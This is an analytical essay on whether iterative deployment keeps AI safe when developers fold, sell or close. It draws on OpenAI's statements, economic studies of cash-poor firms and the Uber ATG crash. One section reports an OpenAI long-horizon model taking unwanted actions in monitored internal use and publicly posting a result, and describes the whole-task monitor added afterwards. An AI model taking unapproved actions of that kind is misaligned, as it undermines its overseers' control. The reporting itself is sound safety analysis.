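# Iterative deployment as a safety argument when AI developers run out of money, sell or close

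## Learning from deployment, and why it needs a developer who stays

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI system in steps and applying what the developer learns from its use to fix it and make the next system safer. OpenAI has long defended the practice as a safety measure in its own right. The rival approach is to hold a system back until its developer can show that it is acceptably safe.

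A fix is any change that removes or reduces a hazard in a system people already use: an update, a restriction, a withdrawal, or a recall (a formal duty or decision to correct a safety defect in products already in use). Making a fix takes staff who understand the system, records of what went wrong, money, and control over the copies in use. AI developers run out of money, sell the business, lose interest in a product or lose the people who built it, and the systems they released sometimes keep working after they go. Whether iterative deployment makes AI safer therefore depends partly on how long developers last and on who takes over from them.

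### OpenAI's case for learning from use

In June 2020 OpenAI began to let outside programmers use its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on the company's own servers. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described what the company had found. Its staff had prepared for political disinformation and, in the case of the programming model Codex, for malware. They later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but much of that misuse was of other kinds, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output, because past influence operations had relied on people writing long texts. A pilot study then showed that the cap hardly affected the number of violations, and the company came to believe that short posts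 amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

OpenAI also applied some lessons to later models. It had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artefact, and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It filtered more for later models, partly with classifiers it had developed to detect violations of its content policy.

By early 2025, OpenAI had made iterative deployment a principle and set out a theory to support it. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person, might arrive. If it arrives in one jump, developers can only practice for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. If it is one step in a series of steadily more useful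 systems, developers learn how to make each system safe from the one before, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI holds the second view. But where a model's risks become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company may test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has built instead of the AI itself. OpenAI also concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

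### July 2026: a fix that arrived

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest recent example. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods, and in May 2026 it had announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, staff saw the model take unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and they paused access.

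OpenAI's response followed the loop closely. Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, which it had been bad at. Older controls judged one action at a time, but staff added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop the session and alert the user. They also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

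A small replay and a few weeks of use are modest evidence that the repair will last and better evidence that the loop can work. But the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The model ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, its users worked for the company, and the people who noticed the trouble could get access stopped. Even so, the model had posted a result in public, and although OpenAI quickly took it down, other people had already seen it and built on it.

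The loop also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and research environments, and put its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring during development at 20%. A developer with three months of cash left would find the delays or the extra computing hard to justify to its creditors, and even OpenAI's ability to pay for them depends on continued funding.

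### Four benefits that come apart

OpenAI gives several reasons for iterative deployment, mostly without distinguishing between them. One, putting the benefits of AI into people's hands, is not about safety. The rest amount to four separate benefits, and a developer's departure affects them very differently.

The most direct benefit is that the developer repairs the product people are using. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, describes how engineers add each failure to a set of tests that later versions must pass. They try a new version alongside the old one, or on a small share of real traffic, and set criteria for returning to the old version if the new one does badly. All of these steps need staff, so once the developer has gone, the repairs stop unless a successor (a person or firm that takes over the system, its staff or its records) picks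 up the work. A developer that eventually fails may still get a fix out first, but the odds depend on how quickly it finds the hazard and how long it has left.

Deployment should also make the same developer's next product safer, because the developer can apply what it learned from the last one, as with the better-filtered training data after GPT-3. This benefit also ends when the developer closes, unless a successor applies the lessons to its own products. Nor is it automatic while the developer is still operating. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers what happens when developers train new language models on material that users of earlier models have, in effect, selected. The users' choices then act as a reward that nobody wrote down or fully understands, and someone has to monitor whether it is pulling the new model away from its safety training, as it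 may.

Other developers and regulators can also learn from a deployment. This benefit can outlive the firm, but only if its staff, data, methods or incident records reach a successor, a regulator or the public. OpenAI plainly wants some of this to happen. In 2022 it was discussing its findings with other companies that deployed language models, and in a July 2026 post it hoped that its account would help the wider field prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for applying the lessons of security incidents involving AI agents to monitoring and incident response. Whatever a developer has published by the time it leaves remains available, but the rest, which can be most of what it learned, goes wherever its files and engineers go. The July post, for example, outlines the new tests but does not include them. A rival could learn from it that long-running models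 need such tests, but would still have to build its own.

The last benefit, time for society to adapt, depends least on the individual developer. OpenAI attributes it to the steady growth of AI models in general. People who have spent some years around chatbots and machine-written spam keep what they have learned, even if the firm that made a particular chatbot no longer exists. But getting used to a hazard does not remove it, and a better-informed public does little to help a user whom a faulty product is harming now.

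So when a developer exits, the first thing lost is the ability to repair the system. This is a problem for the iterative deployment argument, because the prospect of repair is what justifies releasing a system with undiscovered faults.

### How developers leave, and what becomes of the product

An exit is any event after which the original developer no longer maintains the system. In a closure, the firm stops operating and its staff disperse. In a bankruptcy, a court oversees what happens to the firm's assets, and software and user data may be sold to pay creditors. A firm may also sell without going bankrupt, and the buyer may take the whole product or only what it wants, such as the engineers. In a change of business, the firm survives, perhaps with plenty of money, but drops the product. Sometimes the team that knew the product's weak points leaves while the firm carries on and the product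 keeps its name.

These overlap, and a team can leave partly or entirely. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI more capable than humans, after the team's two leaders left in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had co-written the 2022 account of misuse. Miles Brundage, its first author, has also left. OpenAI thus lost people who had learned the early lessons at first hand, though it was in no danger of closing. Because it went on maintaining its models, this was not an exit in the sense used here.

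After an exit, the product can end up in one of three states. In the first, its operator switches it off, which is easy with a hosted system because it runs on the operator's servers. This ends the hazard, so it is a crude sort of fix, but users lose whatever they relied on the product for.

A successor may keep the system running, perhaps without its users noticing much. But a firm can buy the servers and the code without getting the incident records or the people who could explain them. It may also take on the product without any duty to repair it.

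A system is orphaned when people still use it but nobody is both able and obliged to fix it. A buyer may have the source code but no obligation to the users, and a bankrupt developer may be obliged to make a repair but have no engineers left to do it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the clearest candidates because nobody can recall the copies, whatever happens to the developer.

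Which of these states follows depends at least as much on how the product runs as on the kind of exit. A hosted system stops when nobody pays for the servers, but a downloaded model or a device that works offline keeps running. OpenAI said in 2022 that its lessons were most relevant to others who deploy models through an API, though it expected some of them to carry over to open-source release. The July 2026 model was also under the company's control. Much of the best evidence for iterative deployment comes from systems that the developer could shut off.

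### The standing objections

In these three main statements of its case, OpenAI does not discuss what would happen to a deployed system if the company stopped maintaining it. The critics Nolan quotes do not raise this either. They object that a developer who is still present is not careful enough, but several of the problems they describe get worse if the developer leaves.

Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's account of how it released GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse, releasing a partial version first and the full one months later. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes this caution to its old belief in a sudden jump to AGI. Brundage, who took part in the discussions, replied that the belief played no part in the decision. He said OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons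 at each step, which is iterative deployment. To him, the company's account seemed to set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act" and otherwise keep releasing models. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, partly defends OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it in part to work out when to stop. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that beforehand, and OpenAI released it in stages to find out "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". A developer's exit can remove that ability. The lower the burden of proof before release, the more hazards someone will have to repair afterwards.

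Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. OpenAI's next system might differ a great deal from its last. The July 2026 episode supports this concern to some extent, since tests meant for models that work in short bursts missed what a more persistent model would do. In practice, OpenAI has limited exposure to a new model when it differs greatly from the previous one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows the same order, starting with contained research, then internal deployment, then external deployment, and covers incident response and disclosure after that. This approach addresses Trager's point for faults that a limited group of employees will run into within weeks, but it helps less with faults that appear only when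 millions of people outside the company use the model.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, warned that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some failures will come to light only in use. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's model launches and has since resigned, agrees that failures will happen but sees them as a reason against iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that their scale grows as systems become more capable. Robinson wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI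 spokesperson responded in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

That answer has some merit. Besides the August pause, OpenAI dropped a model before release, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* in late September 2026. In the same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This proposal brings OpenAI closer to its critics. It would also make safety depend less on the developer's survival, because a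 hazard that the developer finds and removes before release needs no one to repair it later. But OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes this fast.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made the comparison with medicine earlier, in The Hill's 2023 *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Mizrahi argued that no one would take seriously a drug company that sold a medicine with known safety problems and promised to improve it through gradual release. The company must first test the drug on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi also called the phrase "gradual iterative deployment" empty, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used it twice at a conference without explaining how release would solve anything. That criticism is unfair, since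 OpenAI had described the mechanism, with examples, the year before. The comparison with medicine is stronger. Medicine does learn from use, and Mizrahi mentions the trials that continue after approval to study larger populations and long-term effects, but these follow a demonstration of safety and do not replace it. None of OpenAI's three statements discusses the consent of the people exposed. Trials after approval also need a sponsor that is still in business, and Mizrahi does not discuss what happens when there is none.

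## How likely a fix is before the developer leaves

A simple model illustrates how likely a developer is to find and fix a hidden defect before leaving, depending on how fast it works and how long it lasts. The model does not come from a published study, and its numbers are invented.

### Discovery, repair and exit

Suppose the developer discovers the defect at rate d, fixes it after discovery at rate m, and exits at rate x. All three rates are constant, and none affects the others. An event with a rate of 1/12 a month takes 12 months on average.

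After release, either discovery or exit can come first. In any short period the chance of discovery is proportional to d and the chance of exit to x, so discovery comes first with probability d/(d+x), its share of the total. If the developer exits first, there is no fix. If discovery comes first, either the fix or the exit comes next. With constant rates, a developer that has already survived a year is as likely to last another month as it was on the first day, so the same reasoning applies again and the fix comes first with probability m/(m+x). The developer needs both to go its way. The chance P that it finds and fixes the defect before it exits is therefore

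P = d/(d+x) × m/(m+x)

Suppose a defect takes 12 months on average to discover and 6 more to fix, and the developer leaves after 24 months on average. The chance of discovery before the developer leaves is 24/(24+12), or 0.667. The chance that the fix then also comes in time is 24/(24+6), or 0.8. Multiplying them gives P = 0.53. So a developer that needs an average of 18 months to find and fix a defect, and lasts an average of 24, still leaves before fixing it almost half the time.

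In a third of all cases, the defect goes unfixed because the developer leaves without knowing about it, and in another 13% the developer knows about it but leaves before finishing the repair. Only in the second group can the developer leave a record of the defect that a successor or regulator might read.

If the mean time to exit is longer, at 60 months, the two chances rise to 0.83 and 0.91, and P rises to 0.76. The developer would still leave about one defect in four unrepaired.

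The least realistic assumption is that discovery has no effect on exit. Serious defects often come to light through accidents, which can drive away customers and investors or lead to the loss of a firm's permits. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, exited after an incident. Suppose that discovering the defect cuts the mean time to exit from 24 months to 6. The chance of discovery stays at 0.667, but the fix now has only an even chance of arriving in time, so P falls to 0.33. Halving the time to a fix, from 6 months to 3, would then raise P to 0.44, slightly more than the 0.42 achieved by raising the mean time to exit before discovery from 24 months to 60.

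A constant exit rate is also too pessimistic for some firms. With a mean time to exit of 24 months, it implies a 39% chance of exit within the first year. A firm with enough cash to last exactly 24 months, and no prospect of more, would have a 0.75 probability of finding and fixing the defect in time. It knows its deadline and can put the repair ahead of new features while it still has engineers.

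### Harm after the exit

The expected number of incidents after exit is

(1 − P) × s × h × L

where s is the chance that the product stays in use with nobody to fix it, h is the number of incidents per month, and L is the number of months that people go on using it. With P = 0.53, s = 1, h = 2 and L = 36, the result is about 34 incidents. With s = 0 it is none, whatever the other numbers are. The table gives the result for all three cases, with s = 1.

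| Mean time to exit | Chance of discovery before exit | Chance of a fix after discovery | P | Expected incidents after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 34 |
| 60 months | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 17 |
| 24 months, cut to 6 by discovery | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 48 |

These averages combine very different outcomes. In the first case, there is a 53% chance of no incidents after the exit and a 47% chance of 72 incidents.

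Lowering s can reduce incidents as much as keeping the developer in business longer. In the first case, halving s cuts expected incidents from 34 to 17, about the same improvement as extending the developer's mean lifetime from 24 months to 60. The value of s is close to zero for a hosted system that stops with its operator and close to one for a downloaded model.

The formula leaves out harm before the exit. At two incidents a month, the defect in the first case would cause about 22 incidents before the developer fixed it or left. The formula also leaves out the benefits that users lose when a product stops, and any fixes by a successor, who might repair the product a year late.

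### Why a poor firm may try less hard

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far, that the developer works equally hard on repairs whatever its finances. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people and firms behave when they are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. The threat of liability then gives them too little reason to be careful.

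To apply the argument to a software firm, suppose a defect has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm, and a $500,000 fix would cut the chance to 5%. The fix is worth making because it prevents $1 million of expected harm, twice what it costs. Suppose also that the law imposes strict liability, so the firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A firm with assets of $20 million would have to pay for all of the harm, so the fix saves it $1 million on average and it goes ahead. A firm with assets of $2 million can't lose more than that, so the fix saves it only 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, on average, and leaving the defect alone is cheaper. A firm would break even on the fix if it had assets of $10 million, half the possible harm.

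Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less than proper care. A firm that makes the fix is therefore not liable, so the break-even point in the example drops to $5 million. Shavell concluded that the problem is less serious under negligence for this reason, but the firm with $2 million still doesn't fix the defect. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the comparison between the two rules depends on Shavell's assumption that taking care requires effort but no money. Since AI developers must pay engineers to repair software, the advantage of negligence is less certain for them.

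In Shavell's model of strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A developer that is running out of cash therefore has less and less reason to make repairs as its exit approaches. Shavell also applied the argument to the decision to start a risky activity. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay that much. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to release a system, so a developer that is less likely to be around to make repairs may also have less reason to delay the release.

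Such firms may not insure themselves voluntarily either. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. This is one reason proposed remedies include compulsory insurance and bonds.

But a firm's owners can also lose its future income. Suppose that the firm with $2 million in the bank also expects future income worth $30 million, and that an accident would destroy its reputation and all of that income. It now has $32 million at stake and the fix is worth $1.6 million to it, so it makes the fix. Many promising young companies are in this position, with little cash but large expected income. They have less reason to make the fix when their prospects worsen. If the same firm has only a one-in-ten chance of raising the money it needs to earn that income, its stake shrinks to $5 million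 and the fix is worth $250,000, half of what it costs.

Economists have also found arguments both that debt makes firms neglect safety and that it makes them more careful. Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, point out that shareholders pay for safety measures at once, while creditors bear the cost of accidents if the firm goes bankrupt, which favours neglect. But bankruptcy is expensive and managers want to avoid it. Only about a tenth of firms in financial distress are liquidated, and shareholders often keep something even after a formal bankruptcy. Managers of firms close to bankruptcy may therefore be especially anxious to avoid an accident.

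A firm may also want to make a repair but be unable to pay for it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) argue in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and prevented accidents are hard to measure. A firm short of cash may turn down a safety measure that would have more than paid for itself in the long run. A judgment-proof firm may behave in much the same way, but for a different reason. A loan would help the firm that is short of cash make the repair, but might not change what the judgment-proof firm does.

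### What happened at firms short of money

No one appears to have measured this at AI developers, so the evidence comes from other industries, with some of the earliest from airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit as a share of revenue, before interest and tax) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids counting losses caused by the accidents themselves. The study also adjusted for flight length, experience, international routes, Alaskan conditions and general improvements in safety over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

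In Rose's basic version, this estimate fell slightly short of statistical significance at the 5% level. When Rose compared each airline only with itself over the years, the effect was larger and more precise. This makes it harder to argue that the link exists only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety. The link seemed strongest for the smaller carriers, and there was no clear effect for the largest, but accidents were too rare to establish that the groups differed.

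To get more data, Rose also studied incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers, but at large carriers higher profits went with more reported incidents. Rose warned that incident reports depend partly on an airline's willingness to make them. If struggling airlines hide more incidents, the true effect on small carriers could be larger.

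Cohn and Wardlaw had far more data. They matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces, belonging to 2,251 firms, with the firms' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, injuries at its workplaces the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this is more than the effect earlier studies had found for a safety inspection that ends in a fine. They followed the same workplaces over time, so the result does not simply reflect dangerous industries borrowing more. Injuries were associated with past debt but not future debt, which is some evidence that the injuries weren't causing the debt. Workplaces whose firms held less cash also had more injuries, but this link vanished when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time.

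To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked at three events that gave some firms more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law let companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. The financial crisis hit firms whose debts happened to fall due when banks had stopped lending. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses. The three tests gave broadly similar results, with injuries falling when firms gained cash and rising when they lost it, especially at firms with more debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test covered only 19 affected firms, and each result alone is open to other explanations, but an unrelated cause is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three.

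Lenders can also add to the pressure directly. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set level. If a firm breaks one, its lender gains a say in how the firm is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsens after such violations, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. Earlier research mostly studied the benefits of creditors monitoring managers.

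Recalls are more direct evidence than staff injuries about faults in products that customers use. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher likelihood of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they used shocks to cash flow to test whether the link was causal, and they found more recalls at firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis.

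Firms that recalled more products probably let more defects reach their customers, as Kini and colleagues infer. For iterative deployment, it also matters that a recall is a fix, and that these firms were still there to make it. A count of recalls cannot include defects that a firm concealed or did not discover before it closed. The study is therefore good evidence that a shortage of money leads to more faults, but little evidence of how fast firms short of money repair them.

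### Evidence that points the other way

Golbe and Filer reached a different conclusion about debt. They analysed 5,492 safety inspections at 793 plants in 13 American industries from 1972 to 1987. More profitable firms had fewer serious violations, in line with Rose's results, but firms with more debt were generally safer too. Cohn and Wardlaw, discussing a later version of the work, replied that the sample was small and that inspectors' findings are not the same as injuries, because a firm can save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. Golbe and Filer had themselves noted that a firm in debt may prefer safety measures lenders can easily check, such as approved machinery, to less visible ones such as training. It would then do better in inspections without necessarily being safer.

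Golbe and Filer list earlier studies, which also had mixed results. Railways in financial trouble had weaker safety records, and trucking firms' safety was linked to their finances. A study of nuclear plants found no sign that economic incentives affected safety, and one airline study before Rose's found little connection between finances and safety. Rose attributes the weak results for airlines to small samples, since accidents are rare.

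BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Rose measured the level of profit rather than its distance from a target, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Madsen's findings suggest that a firm narrowly missing its targets may be more tempted to cut back on safety than one plainly in trouble.

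Safety spending may also affect a firm's survival. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive, and survived for less time. The organisations with otherwise good prospects gained most from neglecting safety. The researchers counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating under a new owner, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

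If something similar holds for product safety, a higher repair rate in the simple model comes with a higher rate of exit. Suppose that the developer in the first case spends enough to halve its repair time, from 6 months to 3, but the expense shortens its mean life from 24 months to 18. P then falls slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51. Over time, the surviving developers would also tend to be those that spent less on repairs. The Oregon results do not prove this, since they concern employees rather than customers, and safer organisations may have differed from the others in ways that also shortened their lives. But the results make it hard to assume that careful developers will outlast the others.

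### Starsky Robotics

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, co-founder and chief executive of Starsky Robotics, has described how this can feel from inside. The company, founded in 2015, was developing trucks that drove with nobody on board, supervised by a remote driver who could take over when needed. It closed in March 2020. Seltz-Axmacher explained the failure in a post, which FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure* quotes at length.

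Starsky had published a detailed account of its approach to safety in December 2018 and offered the story to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving. A month later, Seltz-Axmacher met the heads of safety and public relations to work out how to interest the press in safety engineering, but they never found a way. The company also worked hard to document and fix system failures, but "all of that work is invisible", Seltz-Axmacher wrote. Investors expect founders to lie, so they had no reason to believe that an unmanned test run carried only a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. They were more impressed by competitors whose trucks could sometimes change lanes on their own. Seltz-Axmacher estimated that getting from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable takes 10 to 1,000 times more work.

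Starsky raised about $20 million, while its competitor TuSimple raised about $298 million. Seltz-Axmacher had an obvious interest in attributing the gap to Starsky's virtues, but he also gave other reasons, including investors' preference for higher-margin businesses and the disappointing stock market debuts of Uber and Lyft. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes him blaming timing "more than anything else". His account shows how an investor who cannot tell good safety work from empty promises may decline to fund either, but it does not show that attention to safety caused Starsky to fail.

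Investors also disliked Starsky's plan to operate the trucks itself rather than leave that to others. Nobody in these accounts mentions that the plan would have reduced the risk of harm after an exit, since trucks that only Starsky could run would have stopped operating when the company closed.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

Of these findings, Shavell's argument applies most easily to AI developers, because it depends only on how a firm's assets compare with the harm it can cause. It may even apply to rich developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares the most advanced AI with nuclear power, whose worst accidents could cost more than the whole industry could pay. For harm on that scale, every developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages it owed. Rose's finding that profits hardly affected the largest airlines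 would then offer little reassurance about large AI developers, because an airline's possible losses are limited by the number of people on its planes and on the ground.

Safety work is also hard to see at AI developers. Kierans and colleagues say the leading developers' practices are so opaque that outsiders can hardly check their claims. Airlines and factories at least have to record accidents and injuries in a standard form. A small AI developer could stop looking for misuse, or let its safety tests go out of date, and its users might not notice for months.

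The numbers are much harder to transfer to AI developers. Most of these studies measured debt or profits at established companies, while many young AI developers have no profits and depend on money from investors, as Starsky did. The sudden gains and losses of cash that Cohn and Wardlaw studied are probably the closest match to a funding round that succeeds or fails. Software also differs from machinery because a developer with a tested repair for a hosted system can apply it to every user's copy at little cost, whereas a factory must replace worn parts one by one. But a firm that runs out of money loses the people who find faults and test repairs.

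The measured effects are also fairly small. No study measures how much a given rise in injuries translates into slower repairs, but if a shortage of money slowed both discovery and repair by a tenth, P would fall only from 0.53 to 0.50 in the first case of the simple model. Being close to exit matters far more than being somewhat short of money. But most of the firms in these studies were large and had years ahead of them. Hardly any of the evidence concerns a firm with three months of cash left, where both the judgment-proof problem and the lack of money should be worst. If such a firm worked at half its usual speed on both discovery and repair, P would fall to 0.33, as low as when discovering a defect itself drives the developer towards exit.

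## Uber ATG and Argo AI: what happened to the lessons

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) and Argo AI both spent years developing driverless cars, and both left the field without going bankrupt. Uber sold ATG to a rival developer, Aurora, in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen, Argo's main investors, closed it in October 2022 and took the staff and technology they wanted. Each developer operated its own test cars, which came off the road when it left, so neither exit left a system in use without a developer. But the exits put at risk the knowledge the two developers had gained, which was supposed to make later driverless cars safer.

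### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's automated Volvo SUVs killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's recordings from ATG. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail.

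The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. An object's past positions normally helped the software predict its path, but the software discarded them whenever it changed the classification. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would keep to that lane. As a result, it did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. It planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

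ATG had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking so that it would not brake hard for the software's false alarms. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

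Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, but this was disabled whenever ATG's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, had broadly similar results on a closed course, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

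The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed ATG for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

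### What ATG already knew

ATG could have learned much of this without a crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they came across people crossing outside crosswalks, and ATG used motorised dummies to train operators for that situation. But when a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk, the software did not include crossing the road among their possible goals.

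ATG also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in the autumn of 2017 ATG cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

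ATG's collision record would have given little warning of the Tempe crash. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode before then, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit ATG's car. The warnings were in ordinary driving and in disciplinary files, and nobody had the full-time job of looking for them there. ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. The people who trained operators knew about jaywalkers, but ATG did not use that knowledge to change the software.

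The simple model of discovery and repair does not cover this kind of failure. ATG had arguably discovered the hazard through use long before the crash, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument, but it had not begun to fix it. Another 50,000 trips would have produced more of the same information. ATG lacked a reliable way to turn what its staff saw into design changes.

The NTSB expected a system under development to fail, so it wanted several independent safeguards around it. It did not object to iterative development itself, but ATG had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second operator and limited its own software's braking without adding equivalent safeguards.

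### The repairs

ATG stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. ATG carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one. Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* dates the return to testing to July 2018, but people were driving the cars then. ATG resumed automated driving on public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, with most of the following changes in place.

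| Fault | Kind | What ATG did |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object | Engineering | Kept the positions |
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Engineering | Added crossing there as a possible goal |
| The car delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard just to soften a collision | Engineering | Removed the delay and allowed hard braking in both cases |
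| ATG's system disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Engineering | Changed its own radar frequency and left Volvo's system on |
| One operator worked alone, with few checks | Organisational | Restored the second operator and added a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor |
| The head of operations doubled as safety manager | Organisational | Set up a safety department separate from development and testing |
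| No company-wide system for managing safety | Organisational | Began to build one |

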